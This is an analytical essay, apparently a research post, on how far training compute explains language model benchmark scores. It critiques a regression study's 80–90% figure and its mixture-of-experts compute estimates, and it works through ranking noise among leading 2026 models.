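In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argued that the link between compute and performance is becoming less reliable and is hard to predict. Much of the evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In two years, the best score by a model with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15%, and a growing number of larger models scored below the best small one. For example, Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters.

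Hooker gives several reasons. A model needs less training text when the text is cleaner. Instruction tuning, distillation, preference training, and letting a model search documents or use tools all improve it with little extra compute. Extra parameters go largely towards learning rare cases, which today's networks do inefficiently. A new architecture could also invalidate any trend fitted to the old one, as happened in image recognition after 2012.

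Hooker has since made a similar case in a second essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. Dubach (2026), summarizing it in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, adds that scaling laws reliably predict pretraining loss but not performance on actual tasks.

These comparisons use parameter counts, so they are weaker evidence about compute than they seem. Falcon 180B has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but it trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, compared with about 15 trillion for Llama 3 8B. Training compute works out to $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for Falcon and $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ for Llama, so Falcon used about five times as much.

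Falcon 180B was also a weak model for its compute. Llama 2 70B came out two months earlier, used less than a quarter as much compute, and has a slightly higher ECI (113.6 against 111.3). Comparing the best small models with disappointing large ones shows that compute doesn't guarantee a good result, but it doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

The compute used to train small models has also grown over time. Llama 3 8B is barely bigger than Llama 2 7B, but Meta trained it with almost nine times the compute, and its ECI is 22 points higher. By the family slopes, the extra compute accounts for roughly 6 to 10 of those points, so most of the gain came from better data and methods. This supports Hooker's broader argument that FLOP alone is a poor summary of a model.

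Better methods can raise every model's score by a similar amount without changing how steeply scores rise with compute. The relationship between compute and scores would loosen only if that slope flattened or the models scattered more widely around it. Within families that share a training recipe, Ruan and colleagues still found that compute explained more than 90% of the variation in capability.

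The slope may be flatter in newer model families, though. The two families from 2023 have slopes of 0.18 and 0.20, and the two from 2024 have slopes of 0.12 and 0.15. The 0.15 is for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which Ho and colleagues could add only when they included distilled models. Each family has only a handful of models, so this is weak evidence at best. The newer families also contain larger models that score higher, so the pattern could reflect the scale of the index rather than a change over time.

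Hooker's conclusion about regulation is better supported than the claim about a weakening link. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, then a year after one model just reaches the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, an equally capable model could be trained with a sixth of that compute and fall below the threshold. Hooker recommends a threshold that adjusts to the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk.

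### The speed-ups of 2024 and 2026

AI progress has accelerated twice in recent years, and neither case fits well with the idea that compute alone drove it. If it had, progress should have accelerated only when training compute began to grow faster.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, labs also started using more compute to answer questions at about the same time, so it is hard to say which change mattered most. An index based on one benchmark, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on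 such conditions.

OpenAI's pretraining loss fell at a nearly steady pace during this period. On the company's own sample of code, it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-4.5 reached 0.876 in early 2025. What labs did after pretraining therefore contributed a lot to the stronger results of 2024 and 2025.

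The second speed-up is in pretraining. Cotra and colleagues date it to February 2026, after which OpenAI's loss fell about seven times as fast as before. That loss has since fallen below 0.8, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. Raschka takes the record as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued.

Steady growth in compute would not produce such a bend. Under a scaling law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above its floor shrinks by the same percentage each time, so the yearly fall gets smaller. Here it became seven times larger. Training runs grew much faster in 2026, methods improved a great deal, or both.

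The size of the fall gives a rough idea of how much compute could have contributed. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, and no floor, the 13% drop from GPT-4.5's 0.876 to 0.76 would take 17 times the compute. If OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 GB200 chips for three to four months, that run used only 1.4 to 8 times as much compute as GPT-4.5's.

OpenAI's earlier models suggest an even larger shortfall. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6 to 27 times as much compute as GPT-4, but its loss was only about 4% lower. Even if all of that improvement came from compute, the exponent would be at most 0.022. At that rate, reaching 0.76 would take several hundred times the compute of GPT-4.5. Bigger runs therefore probably explain only part of the drop, unless OpenAI used far more compute than its known hardware suggests.

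Both calculations could be far off. The exponent of 0.05 comes from small models and different text, and GPT-4.5 may have made unusually poor use of its compute. OpenAI could also have lowered its loss on this test by training on more code, or on code more like its own. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki acknowledges a further difficulty: nobody knows how low the loss can go.

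The timing fits a combination of better methods and more compute. gw notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months after Spud, and outsiders usually estimate that a lab's largest training runs take three to four months. These intervals are consistent with gw's account that pretraining stalled and then caught up rapidly, which gw presents as the leading explanation rather than as established fact.

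## Splitting performance between compute, time, developer and model

Mertens and colleagues used one regression to separate the effects of larger training runs, better methods shared across the industry and differences in skill between labs. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and looked at how MMLU-Pro scores varied with training compute, release date and developer. They attributed the remaining variation to the individual model.

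Most of the scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers only open models. To include proprietary ones, the team added 87 models from a leaderboard run by TIGER Lab, which created MMLU-Pro. Developers reported some of those scores themselves. The team left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data don't include the compute models use while answering.

The sample of 809 models is less varied than it looks. The team found how many tokens of text 211 base models were trained on, and 770 models on the leaderboard are either these or adapted versions of them. They gave each adapted version its base model's token count, so two hobbyists' versions of the same Llama model enter the regression with the same compute, and compute can't explain any difference between their scores.

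### The regression

The equation extends the log-odds line from the first section with terms for date and developer:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is model $i$'s score, corrected for guessing, and $c_i$ is its training compute, calculated as six times parameters times tokens. The slope $\beta_c$ is 0.789. The period effect $\delta_t$ is the same for every model released in period $t$, so it measures progress that all developers share. There are three periods of nine months to a year, and the first has an effect of zero. The developer effect $\nu_j$, which the paper calls "secret sauce", is the same for every model from developer $j$. Ten major developers have their own effect. The rest fall into three groups by the average compute of their models, and the group with the least compute has an effect of zero. The residual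 $\varepsilon_i$ is the difference between a model's actual result and the result the other terms predict.

The published coefficients are enough to work through two examples. Llama 2 70B had the best score in the first period, 30.2%, and GPT-4.5 had the best in the last, 84.6%.

| Term (log-odds) | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −21.10 | −21.10 | 0 |
| Compute | 18.86 | 21.78 | +2.92 |
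| Release period | 0 | 0.69 | +0.69 |
| Developer | 0.54 | 0.81 | +0.27 |
| Model (residual) | 0.87 | −0.47 | −1.34 |
| Total | −0.84 | 1.70 | +2.54 |

Without the residual, the equation predicts a score of about 15% for Llama 2 70B and 90% for GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B did much better than a typical Meta model with the same compute, and GPT-4.5 did somewhat worse than a typical OpenAI one.

The equation assumes that ten times the compute is worth the same to every developer, and that a developer's advantage stays constant for two and a half years. If a lab improves faster than the others, its later gains end up in the residuals. The slope rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.77 and then 0.80, but the differences were not statistically significant. This result doesn't support the idea that extra compute was losing its value, which was a possible reading of the flatter slopes for newer model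 families in Ho and colleagues' data.

### Dividing up the variance

Compute, period and developer together explain 52.6% of the variance in log-odds across all 809 models. Because they overlap, the share credited to each depends on the order in which an analyst enters them. Suppose that in some sample compute alone gives an R² of 0.40, developer alone gives 0.30, and both together give 0.50. Entering compute first credits it with 0.40 and developer with the remaining 0.10. Entering developer first credits it with 0.30 and leaves 0.20 for compute.

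Mertens and colleagues used the Shapley method, which comes from game theory and takes the average over every possible order. In the example, compute gets (0.40 + 0.20)/2 = 0.30 and developer gets (0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.20. With $k$ groups of predictors, the share of group $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{k!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[R^2(\text{groups up to and including } j) - R^2(\text{groups before } j)\right]$$

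Compute, period and developer can be added to the regression in six orders, and each factor's share is its average contribution to R² across them. The shares always add up to the full R², which makes them easy to report, but splitting the overlap evenly is a convention. If a lab has both large models and good methods because it is rich, no statistical rule can determine how much credit belongs to model size and how much to methods.

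| Sample | Models | R² | Compute | Developer | Period | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.526 | 32% | about 18% | about 3% | 47% |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.637 | 45% | 14% | about 5% | 36% |

Compute is the largest single factor in both samples, but across all models the unexplained share is larger. Compute's share is higher among the major developers, probably because that sample excludes most of the versions adapted by small teams. When the 122 models are split into lower-compute and higher-compute halves, the developer share reaches as much as 34%, because compute varies less within each half.

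Shared progress explains a small share of the variance even though its effect is large. Matching a given score took 7.5 times as much compute in the first period as in the last. The share is small because a predictor explains little variance when most models have nearly the same value of it, and the effects of the second and third periods are almost identical, at 0.702 and 0.692. Taken at face value, these effects put all the shared progress before mid-2024. Over the roughly 1.6 years between the middles of the first and last periods, a factor of 7.5 is about 3.5 a year, well inside the wide range around Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate.

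### From effects to compute factors

The factor of 7.5 comes from turning an effect in log-odds into the amount of extra compute that would have had the same effect:

$$M = 10^{\,\text{effect}/0.789}$$

For the last period, 0.692/0.789 = 0.877, and $10^{0.877}$ = 7.5. The same conversion applies to developers. A factor of 5 means that a developer needs only a fifth of the compute a typical small developer needs to get the same score. The ranges in the table below are 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors, with the slope fixed at 0.789.

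| Developer | Effect (standard error) | Compute factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 (0.07) | 61 | 41–92 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 (0.09) | 60 | 37–99 |
| 01-AI | 1.07 (0.16) | 23 | 9–57 |
| xAI | 0.89 (0.75) | 13 | 0.2–950 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 (0.69) | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 (0.66) | 9 | 0.2–390 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 (0.20) | 7 | 2–22 |
| Google | 0.63 (0.20) | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | 0.54 (0.28) | 5 | 1–23 |
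| DeepSeek | 0.28 (0.22) | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

The estimates are least informative for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The data are consistent with OpenAI being hundreds of times as efficient as a small developer or only a fifth as efficient.

Most of this uncertainty probably comes from the slope. To compare OpenAI with a small developer, the regression subtracts the estimated benefit of OpenAI's much larger training runs. If these are 3.5 orders of magnitude larger, changing the slope by one standard error (0.19) shifts the developer effect by 0.67, about the size of the standard errors in the table. The same error would shift all three labs' effects in the same direction, so the differences between them are less uncertain than they look in the table.

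Those differences are small. The regression estimates xAI to be 1.5 times as efficient as Anthropic, and OpenAI 1.2 times. OpenAI moves ahead of xAI when the regression includes only major developers. Each lab has only a few models in the data, and the compute figures for many of them are outsiders' guesses. An error of a factor of two in those guesses would reorder the three labs. The regression gives good evidence that developers differ in efficiency, but almost none about which of these three had the best methods.

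Dividing by the slope also makes compute factors fragile, because a small slope turns a bad score into an implausibly large factor. Among the 61 major-developer models with the most compute, the slope is only 0.467, and the regression measures the other developers against Nvidia. Their effects run from 2.0 to 2.8. Under the same formula, these would imply that Meta used compute about 20,000 times as efficiently as Nvidia, and xAI more than a million times. These factors are not credible. Nvidia's few large models in the sample must have scored badly, and the small slope exaggerated the difference.

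### Differences between models from the same developer

Models differ a great deal even after allowing for developer, period and compute. Among models from the ten major developers, one at the 10th percentile of the residuals would need 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. The gap is about 1.27 in log-odds, roughly the difference between scores of 35% and 65%. On MATH Level 5, a second benchmark, the compute factor is 186.

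That spread is wider than the one between most developers. Excluding Microsoft and Nvidia, the highest compute factor in the table is ten times the lowest. Knowing which lab made a model is therefore less useful for predicting its score than the phrase "secret sauce" might suggest.

Some of the 41-fold spread comes from errors in the compute figures, differences in how developers ran the test, and specialization, rather than from efficiency. A model tuned for conversation or code may do poorly on MMLU-Pro without being badly trained. Mertens and colleagues mention experimentation, fine-tuning and specialization as likely causes, but the data aren't enough to separate their effects.

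### Where the 80–90% comes from

The study's best-known result is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a notice from the group behind the study, repeats it as "80 to 90 percent of performance is explained by scale alone". The figure is compute's share of a single model's predicted log-odds, not an R². For the two models in the table, that share is 77% (Llama 2 70B) and 88% (GPT-4.5).

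Such a share depends on where compute starts to count. GPT-4.5's compute term is 21.78 and the constant is −21.10, and nothing in the data determines how much of the one to set against the other. A logarithm has no natural zero. Mertens and colleagues don't give their starting point, but their percentages fit one of about $10^{18}$ FLOP. Other choices give quite different results:

| Compute counted from | Compute's share, Llama 2 70B | Compute's share, GPT-4.5 |
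|---|---|---|
| 1 FLOP | 93% | 95% |
| $10^{18}$ FLOP | 77% | 88% |
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 52% | 81% |

The difference between the two models doesn't have this problem, because the starting point cancels out in the subtraction. An appendix to the paper reports this version. GPT-4.5 scores 2.5 log-odds higher than Llama 2 70B. Compute adds 2.9, which is more than the whole gain, shared progress and OpenAI's advantage over Meta add another 1.0, and the residuals subtract 1.3. This is a better basis for the claim that scale drove the frontier, and it attributes an even larger share to compute than the 80–90% figure does.

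The comparison is still between two models released about a year and a half apart, whose compute differs by a factor of 5,000 in the team's data. With a gap that large, the compute term will nearly always dominate. Two labs releasing models in the same month might differ in compute by a factor of three, which adds only 0.38 log-odds at the same slope. That is less than a third of the gap between a good and a bad model from one developer, so the 80–90% figure describes progress over time rather than which lab leads.

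### How much compute did GPT-4.5 use?

Even as a result about progress, it depends heavily on the training compute of GPT-4.5, which Mertens and colleagues enter as $10^{27.6}$ FLOP, or $4 \times 10^{27}$. They took the sizes and token counts of 16 models from *Models Table*, a spreadsheet on the website LifeArchitect.ai, and acknowledged that these figures were very uncertain. They used them because they would otherwise have had to leave out the most important proprietary models.

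*Models Table* lists GPT-4.5 at 5.4 trillion parameters. At that size, $10^{27.6}$ FLOP works out to about 120 trillion training tokens, eight times what Meta used for Llama 3 8B. But according to its notes, the spreadsheet counts all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model, while the compute formula needs only the active ones. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's design, but outsiders generally assume it is a mixture-of-experts model. If so, the calculation overstates its compute several times over.

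In *GPT-4.5*, the blogger lennxa quotes an estimate that the model has 5–7 trillion parameters, about 600 billion of them active, and used about ten times the compute of GPT-4. Replacing 5.4 trillion parameters with 600 billion cuts the compute to $4.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, close to $10^{26.6}$. Ten times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is $2.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Both numbers are uncertain, but each is at most a ninth of the figure used in the regression.

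Epoch AI's evidence on the cluster and the length of the run supports the same conclusion, implying $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ to $5.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. To reach $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 165 days, OpenAI would have needed about 700,000 H100s, and Josh You estimated in Transformer that it had fewer GPUs than that in total at the start of 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $5.5 billion, more than Epoch AI thinks OpenAI spent on all its research compute in 2024.

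The estimate of $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on Epoch AI's list of large models is probably too low, because Epoch AI inferred it from the benchmark scores of a model that performed worse than expected for its size.

The figures in *Models Table* may be partly circular too. Its compiler, Alan Thompson (2026), who is not the study's co-author Neil Thompson, says he estimates undisclosed model sizes from the model's price, the developer's hardware, private information from labs, and jumps in benchmark scores between generations, including scores on MMLU-Pro. In the regression, a size he inferred from an MMLU-Pro score would then help to explain that same score. He says the true sizes are within about a factor of two of his estimates, and cites Grok-3, which he had estimated at 3 trillion parameters before xAI's chief executive confirmed that number. But the public *Models Table* list still gives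 Grok-3 as 928 billion.

The next table shows the part of the 2.5 log-odds gain that compute accounts for under different assumptions. The first column of results uses the slope for all models, and the second uses 0.467, the slope for major developers' larger models.

| Compute of GPT-4.5 (FLOP) | Basis | Gain from compute, slope 0.789 | Gain from compute, slope 0.467 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{27.6}$ | *Models Table* | 2.9 | 1.7 |
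| $10^{26.6}$ | One tenth of that | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| $10^{26.1}$ to $10^{26.7}$ | Hardware | 1.7–2.2 | 1.0–1.3 |
| $10^{25.8}$ | Benchmark scores | 1.5 | 0.9 |

If we correct only GPT-4.5's compute, from $10^{27.6}$ to $10^{26.6}$ FLOP, and keep the original slope, compute still accounts for 2.1 of the 2.5, or 84%, so scale remains the main driver. The correction also raises GPT-4.5's residual from −0.47 to +0.32, so the model looks better than average instead of inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

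The slope matters as much as the compute figure. Among major developers' smaller models, the slope is 1.096, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to 75%. Among their larger models, the slope is 0.467, and the same increase in compute would raise the score only to 61%. The gap between the two slopes is more than twice its standard error, so it is probably not just chance. The lower slope seems the natural one to use for the frontier, since Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 are both large models. With that slope, compute accounts for only about half of the gain at $10^{26.6}$ FLOP.

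But the low slope may result from errors in the compute estimates. Random errors in a predictor flatten the fitted regression line, and the compute estimates for large proprietary models are the least certain in the sample. Overstating the compute of the strongest models flattens the line further, because it spreads the same gain in score over a wider range of compute. With accurate figures, the slope for large models would probably be steeper than 0.467, which would restore some of the share of performance attributed to compute.

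### The check without outside estimates

Because the LifeArchitect figures are open to question, Mertens and colleagues repeated their full analysis on the 793 models that don't depend on them. GPT-4.5 drops out, and DeepSeek V3 becomes the best model of the last period, with a score of 73.2% and $10^{25.8}$ FLOP. Compute contributes 1.5 log-odds to the gain since Llama 2 70B. They conclude that scaling remains the dominant source of progress at the frontier.

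The table that reports this check wrongly gives the total gain as 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5. Going from 30.2% to 73.2% is a gain of only 1.8. The listed contributions add up to 1.2, which matches neither figure. If the compute term is right, it accounts for a little over 80% of the true gain.

There is a more serious problem with the compute figure. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 685 billion parameters in *Models Table*'s count, and only 37 billion of them are active for each token. DeepSeek trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying by the total number of parameters gives

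$$6 \times (6.85 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.2 \times 10^{25} \approx 10^{25.8} \text{ FLOP}$$

which is the figure in the study. With the active parameters it is $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, or $10^{24.5}$. The study therefore seems to overstate DeepSeek V3's training compute by a factor of almost 19.

With the lower figure and the same slope, compute accounts for about 0.5 of the 1.8 log-odds gained, or a little over a quarter. DeepSeek V3 used about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which isn't enough to take a model from 30% to 73%. A full correction would require recalculating compute for every mixture-of-experts model in the sample and refitting the regression, which would also change the slope. Until someone does that, the check can't confirm the 80–90% figure. It suggests that better methods accounted for most of the gain in at least one rise to the top of the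 open models.

The same error may explain why DeepSeek ranks last among the ten developers, which is surprising for a lab known for its efficiency. If the study overstated the compute of every DeepSeek model as much as it did V3's, DeepSeek's compute factor would be about 43 rather than 2.3, and it would rank third. The correction would be smaller if some of the DeepSeek models in the sample are not mixtures of experts.

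### What a developer effect contains

A developer effect is everything a lab's models have in common after controlling for compute and date. Mertens and colleagues give fine-tuning strategies, high-quality data, teacher models and good engineering as examples. The regression doesn't include the compute used to train a teacher model.

Nvidia's Minitron 4B is the study's example of rising efficiency, as the smallest model in the last period to score at least 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 needed $10^{23.1}$ FLOP to do that in the first period, while Minitron needed $10^{21.4}$, about a fiftieth as much. In the regression, shared progress contributes 0.7 log-odds and Nvidia's own advantage 0.8. However, Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the smaller model with the original as its teacher. At 4 billion parameters, $10^{21.4}$ FLOP covers only about 100 billion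 tokens of this retraining. Nvidia had trained the original on 8 trillion tokens, which takes about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, nearly 300 times as much. Counting the original's training would put Minitron's compute above Flan-UL2's.

A similar question applies to Microsoft's effect, the other one near 60, because its small Phi models learned largely from synthetic text written by bigger models. Both companies are clearly skilled at making small models, but part of their advantage comes from other models' compute.

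Developers may also differ in how closely their training resembles the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this, as distinct from cheating, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, using 56 base models of up to 70 billion parameters. A developer can add multiple-choice questions to its training text, or choose the data mixture that does best on benchmarks, without seeing the test questions themselves. Its models still learn the form of the test, which other developers' models may not.

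The team first compared models trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. With the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then trained every model on the same material, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, and the gap disappeared.

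A second experiment suggests that the question format is the cause. The usual procedure for two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, checks which answer a model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and newer models had no advantage under it. When the team rewrote the same questions as multiple choice with lettered options, newer models had a large advantage. Memorized test questions can't easily explain the difference, since the content was the same both times.

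Developers' advantages shrank in the same way. Before the extra training, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 and Pythia models trained with the same compute. Pythia, an older family of research models, did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend. On MMLU, the average model moved 4.8 places in the ranking of 56, and one moved 16. Ruan and colleagues had found that some model families turn compute into capability more efficiently than others, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that preparation for the test may be the main reason.

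Their results may also help explain the large unexplained share in the regression. After the older models were trained on 64,000 practice questions, the R² of a straight line between log compute and MMLU score rose from 0.63 to 0.95, so much of the apparent difference in quality between models came from how much earlier training they had on such questions.

The same preparation had a much weaker effect on MMLU-Pro, the test that Mertens and colleagues used. It closed only 19% of the gap between newer and older models, and the remaining gap was statistically significant. One reason could be that MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while most of the practice questions had four. Removing six wrong options from each question shrank the remaining gap from 2.4 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. On MATH Level 5, preparation closed a third of the gap. Training for the test is therefore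 a proven explanation for differences on the older benchmarks but a partial one on MMLU-Pro, where some of the period and developer effects probably reflect real improvements in method.

It is less clear how far this applies to the leading labs, because the experiment covers only open models trained with at most about $10^{24}$ FLOP. Retraining them required full access to each model. Outsiders could repeat the experiment on most of the models behind the Meta, Qwen and Microsoft effects, but not on the proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, whose effects are already the most uncertain in the regression.

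## How well compute predicts the order among the top models

A tenfold difference in training compute usually shows up as a clear gap in capability scores, but the gaps among the leading models are much smaller. When Ho and colleagues ranked models in late 2025, the top ten, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another on their capability scale. When scores are this close, slightly better methods or a few months' difference in release date can matter as much as compute, and errors in the compute estimates can hide any relationship that remains.

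### Score gaps expressed as compute

A gap between two scores can be converted into the amount of compute that would close it. In Ho and colleagues' equation, capability rises with the natural logarithm of compute at a rate $k$. If the lower-scoring lab keeps its methods unchanged, it must therefore multiply its compute by

$$\exp\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{k}\right)$$

With $k$ = 0.168, the average for Meta's model families, a gap of 0.2 corresponds to 3.3 times the compute, so the lab in tenth place could have caught the leader with a training run that many times as large. The slopes of the individual families give factors from 2.7 to 5.3. Epoch AI's most reliable compute estimates have an error band of a factor of three, so ranking the ten by published compute could give a different order from their scores even if the scores followed actual compute exactly.

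The top ten models were about as close in Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, with ECI scores from 157.1 to 162.5. That 5.4-point spread is equivalent to 3.8 times the compute. The next table shows the same conversion for the best model from each of eight developers.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Points behind | Compute needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
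| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 1.2× |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 3.6× |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 3.8× |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 4.5× |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 4.9× |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.2× |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.2× |

The last column doesn't estimate how much compute any lab used. Google, for example, is represented by a model from its small Flash class. The conversion also applies a slope from Meta's 2023 and 2024 models to much stronger models. With the flattest of the three slopes, Meta would need 13 times as much compute, rather than six times, to catch up.

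### Why a narrow range weakens the correlation

Suppose a model's score depends only on its training compute and on how efficiently the lab used it. Efficiency can be measured in the same units as compute, since a lab that is twice as efficient gets the result of twice the compute. If the two are unrelated, the variance in scores is proportional to the sum of their variances, and compute's share is

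$$R^2 = \frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

Here $\sigma_C$ is the standard deviation of log compute across the models, in orders of magnitude, and $\sigma_E$ is the standard deviation of log efficiency. The slope cancels out, so R² will be lower among the top models if their training runs are similar in size, even if extra compute helps them just as much as it helps other models.

Across the 809 models Mertens and colleagues studied, those at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as those at the 5th. If the base-10 logarithm of compute is roughly normally distributed, its standard deviation is about 0.95. The standard deviation among the leading models is unknown, but 0.3 is plausible, and would put about two-thirds of them within a factor of two of their average compute.

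If efficiency also has a standard deviation of 0.3, R² is 0.91 across all models and 0.50 among the leaders. A wider spread in efficiency lowers both. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63. With that spread, R² is 0.70 across all models and 0.19 among the leaders. The spread is probably too wide for flagship models, because it also reflects specialized models and errors in the compute figures.

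### Errors in the compute figures

Those values of R² assume that the analyst knows each model's true compute. In practice, the analyst has an estimate, which equals the true log compute plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma_u$. If the errors are unrelated to the models' compute and efficiency, they don't change the covariance between compute and scores. But they raise the variance of the compute figures from $\sigma_C^2$ to $\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_u^2$. R² is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, so it falls in proportion:

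$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = R^2_{\text{true}} \times \frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_u^2}$$

Statisticians call this attenuation. Its size can be estimated from Epoch AI's confidence labels. For "Likely" estimates, the 90% band is one order of magnitude either way. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the standard deviation of the error, $\sigma_u$, is 1/1.645, or about 0.61 orders of magnitude.

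| Label | Error band | $\sigma_u$ | Share of true R² left, all models ($\sigma_C$ = 0.95) | Share left, leaders ($\sigma_C$ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | 0.29 | 91% | 52% |
| Likely | 10× | 0.61 | 71% | 20% |
| Speculative | 31× | 0.91 | 52% | 10% |

With compute estimates of "Likely" quality, the measured R² is about 70% of its true value across all models, but only about a fifth among the leaders. Errors in the estimates lower R² more among the leaders because their compute spans a narrower range. In the example where the labs' compute and efficiency each vary by 0.3, a true R² of 0.50 among the leaders would appear as 0.10, while a true R² of 0.91 across all models would appear as 0.65.

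If compute and scores are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$ (the square root of R²), the chance that the model with more compute in a pair also has the higher score is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$. In this example, with exact compute figures, that chance is 90% for two models drawn from the whole population and 75% for two leading models. With "Likely" estimates, it falls to 80% and 60%, so estimated compute would be a good guide to which of two random models is better, but only slightly better than a coin toss for two leading models.

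Errors in the compute estimates lower R² and flatten the fitted slope by the same proportion. A narrower range of compute doesn't flatten the slope, so it can't explain why Mertens and colleagues' slope falls from 0.885 for all major-developer models to 0.467 for the half with the most compute. Picking models by their scores, as some definitions of the frontier do, would also flatten the slope.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but some common errors are not. If an analyst assumes 40% utilization for every lab and the true figure is 30% for all of them, every estimate is too high by the same factor, so the order of the labs and R² stay the same. The error bands therefore overstate the effect of estimation errors to the extent that labs share them.

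Compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores raise R² instead, because they make a more efficient lab appear to have used more compute. Suppose again that compute and efficiency both vary by 0.3 among the leaders, so the true R² is 0.50. If half of the compute figures are exact and the other half are inferred from scores, R² rises to 0.75. The R² for the same group of models could therefore be 0.10 or 0.75, depending on where the compute figures came from.

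### What a later release is worth

Models in a ranking also differ in age. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency improves sixfold per year. At that rate, a model released six months later gets the same benefit as from $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, times the compute, and one released three months later gets the same benefit as from 1.6 times. Suppose one lab uses $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP for a model released in January, and another uses $10^{26}$ FLOP for one released in July. The July model's compute is equivalent to $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in January, so it should score slightly higher with half the compute.

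The ten best models in the September data came out between 5 March and 13 August 2026. By the same estimate, the newest model's later release gave it an advantage over the oldest equivalent to 2.2 times the compute, compared with the factor of 3.8 between first and tenth place. An analyst can allow for this by adding 0.78 ($\log_{10} 6$) to the base-10 log of compute for each year of later release.

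The correction is rough. Six months could be worth anything from nothing to a factor of seven over Ho and colleagues' full range for the yearly gain. Labs also sometimes delay releasing a finished model, which makes the release date a poor guide to when they chose their training methods. A lab gets the full benefit of waiting only if it discovers the new methods or can learn them from others.

Release timing matters more now that the lead changes so often. The original GPT-4 topped the ECI for almost a year, a record, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In the September data, 13 models set a new high score between September 2024 and June 2026. By then, 12 of them had lost first place after holding it for a median of 52 days, and the lead had passed from one company to another five times.

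The typical new leader beat the old one by 2.2 points, equivalent to 1.7 times the compute. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, 52 days of progress is equivalent to 1.3 times the compute, or about one point. Nearly half of a typical winning margin could therefore come from the new leader's later release date. A lab with more compute than its rivals may still spend much of the year in second place because they have released models more recently.

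### The argument that leaders will converge

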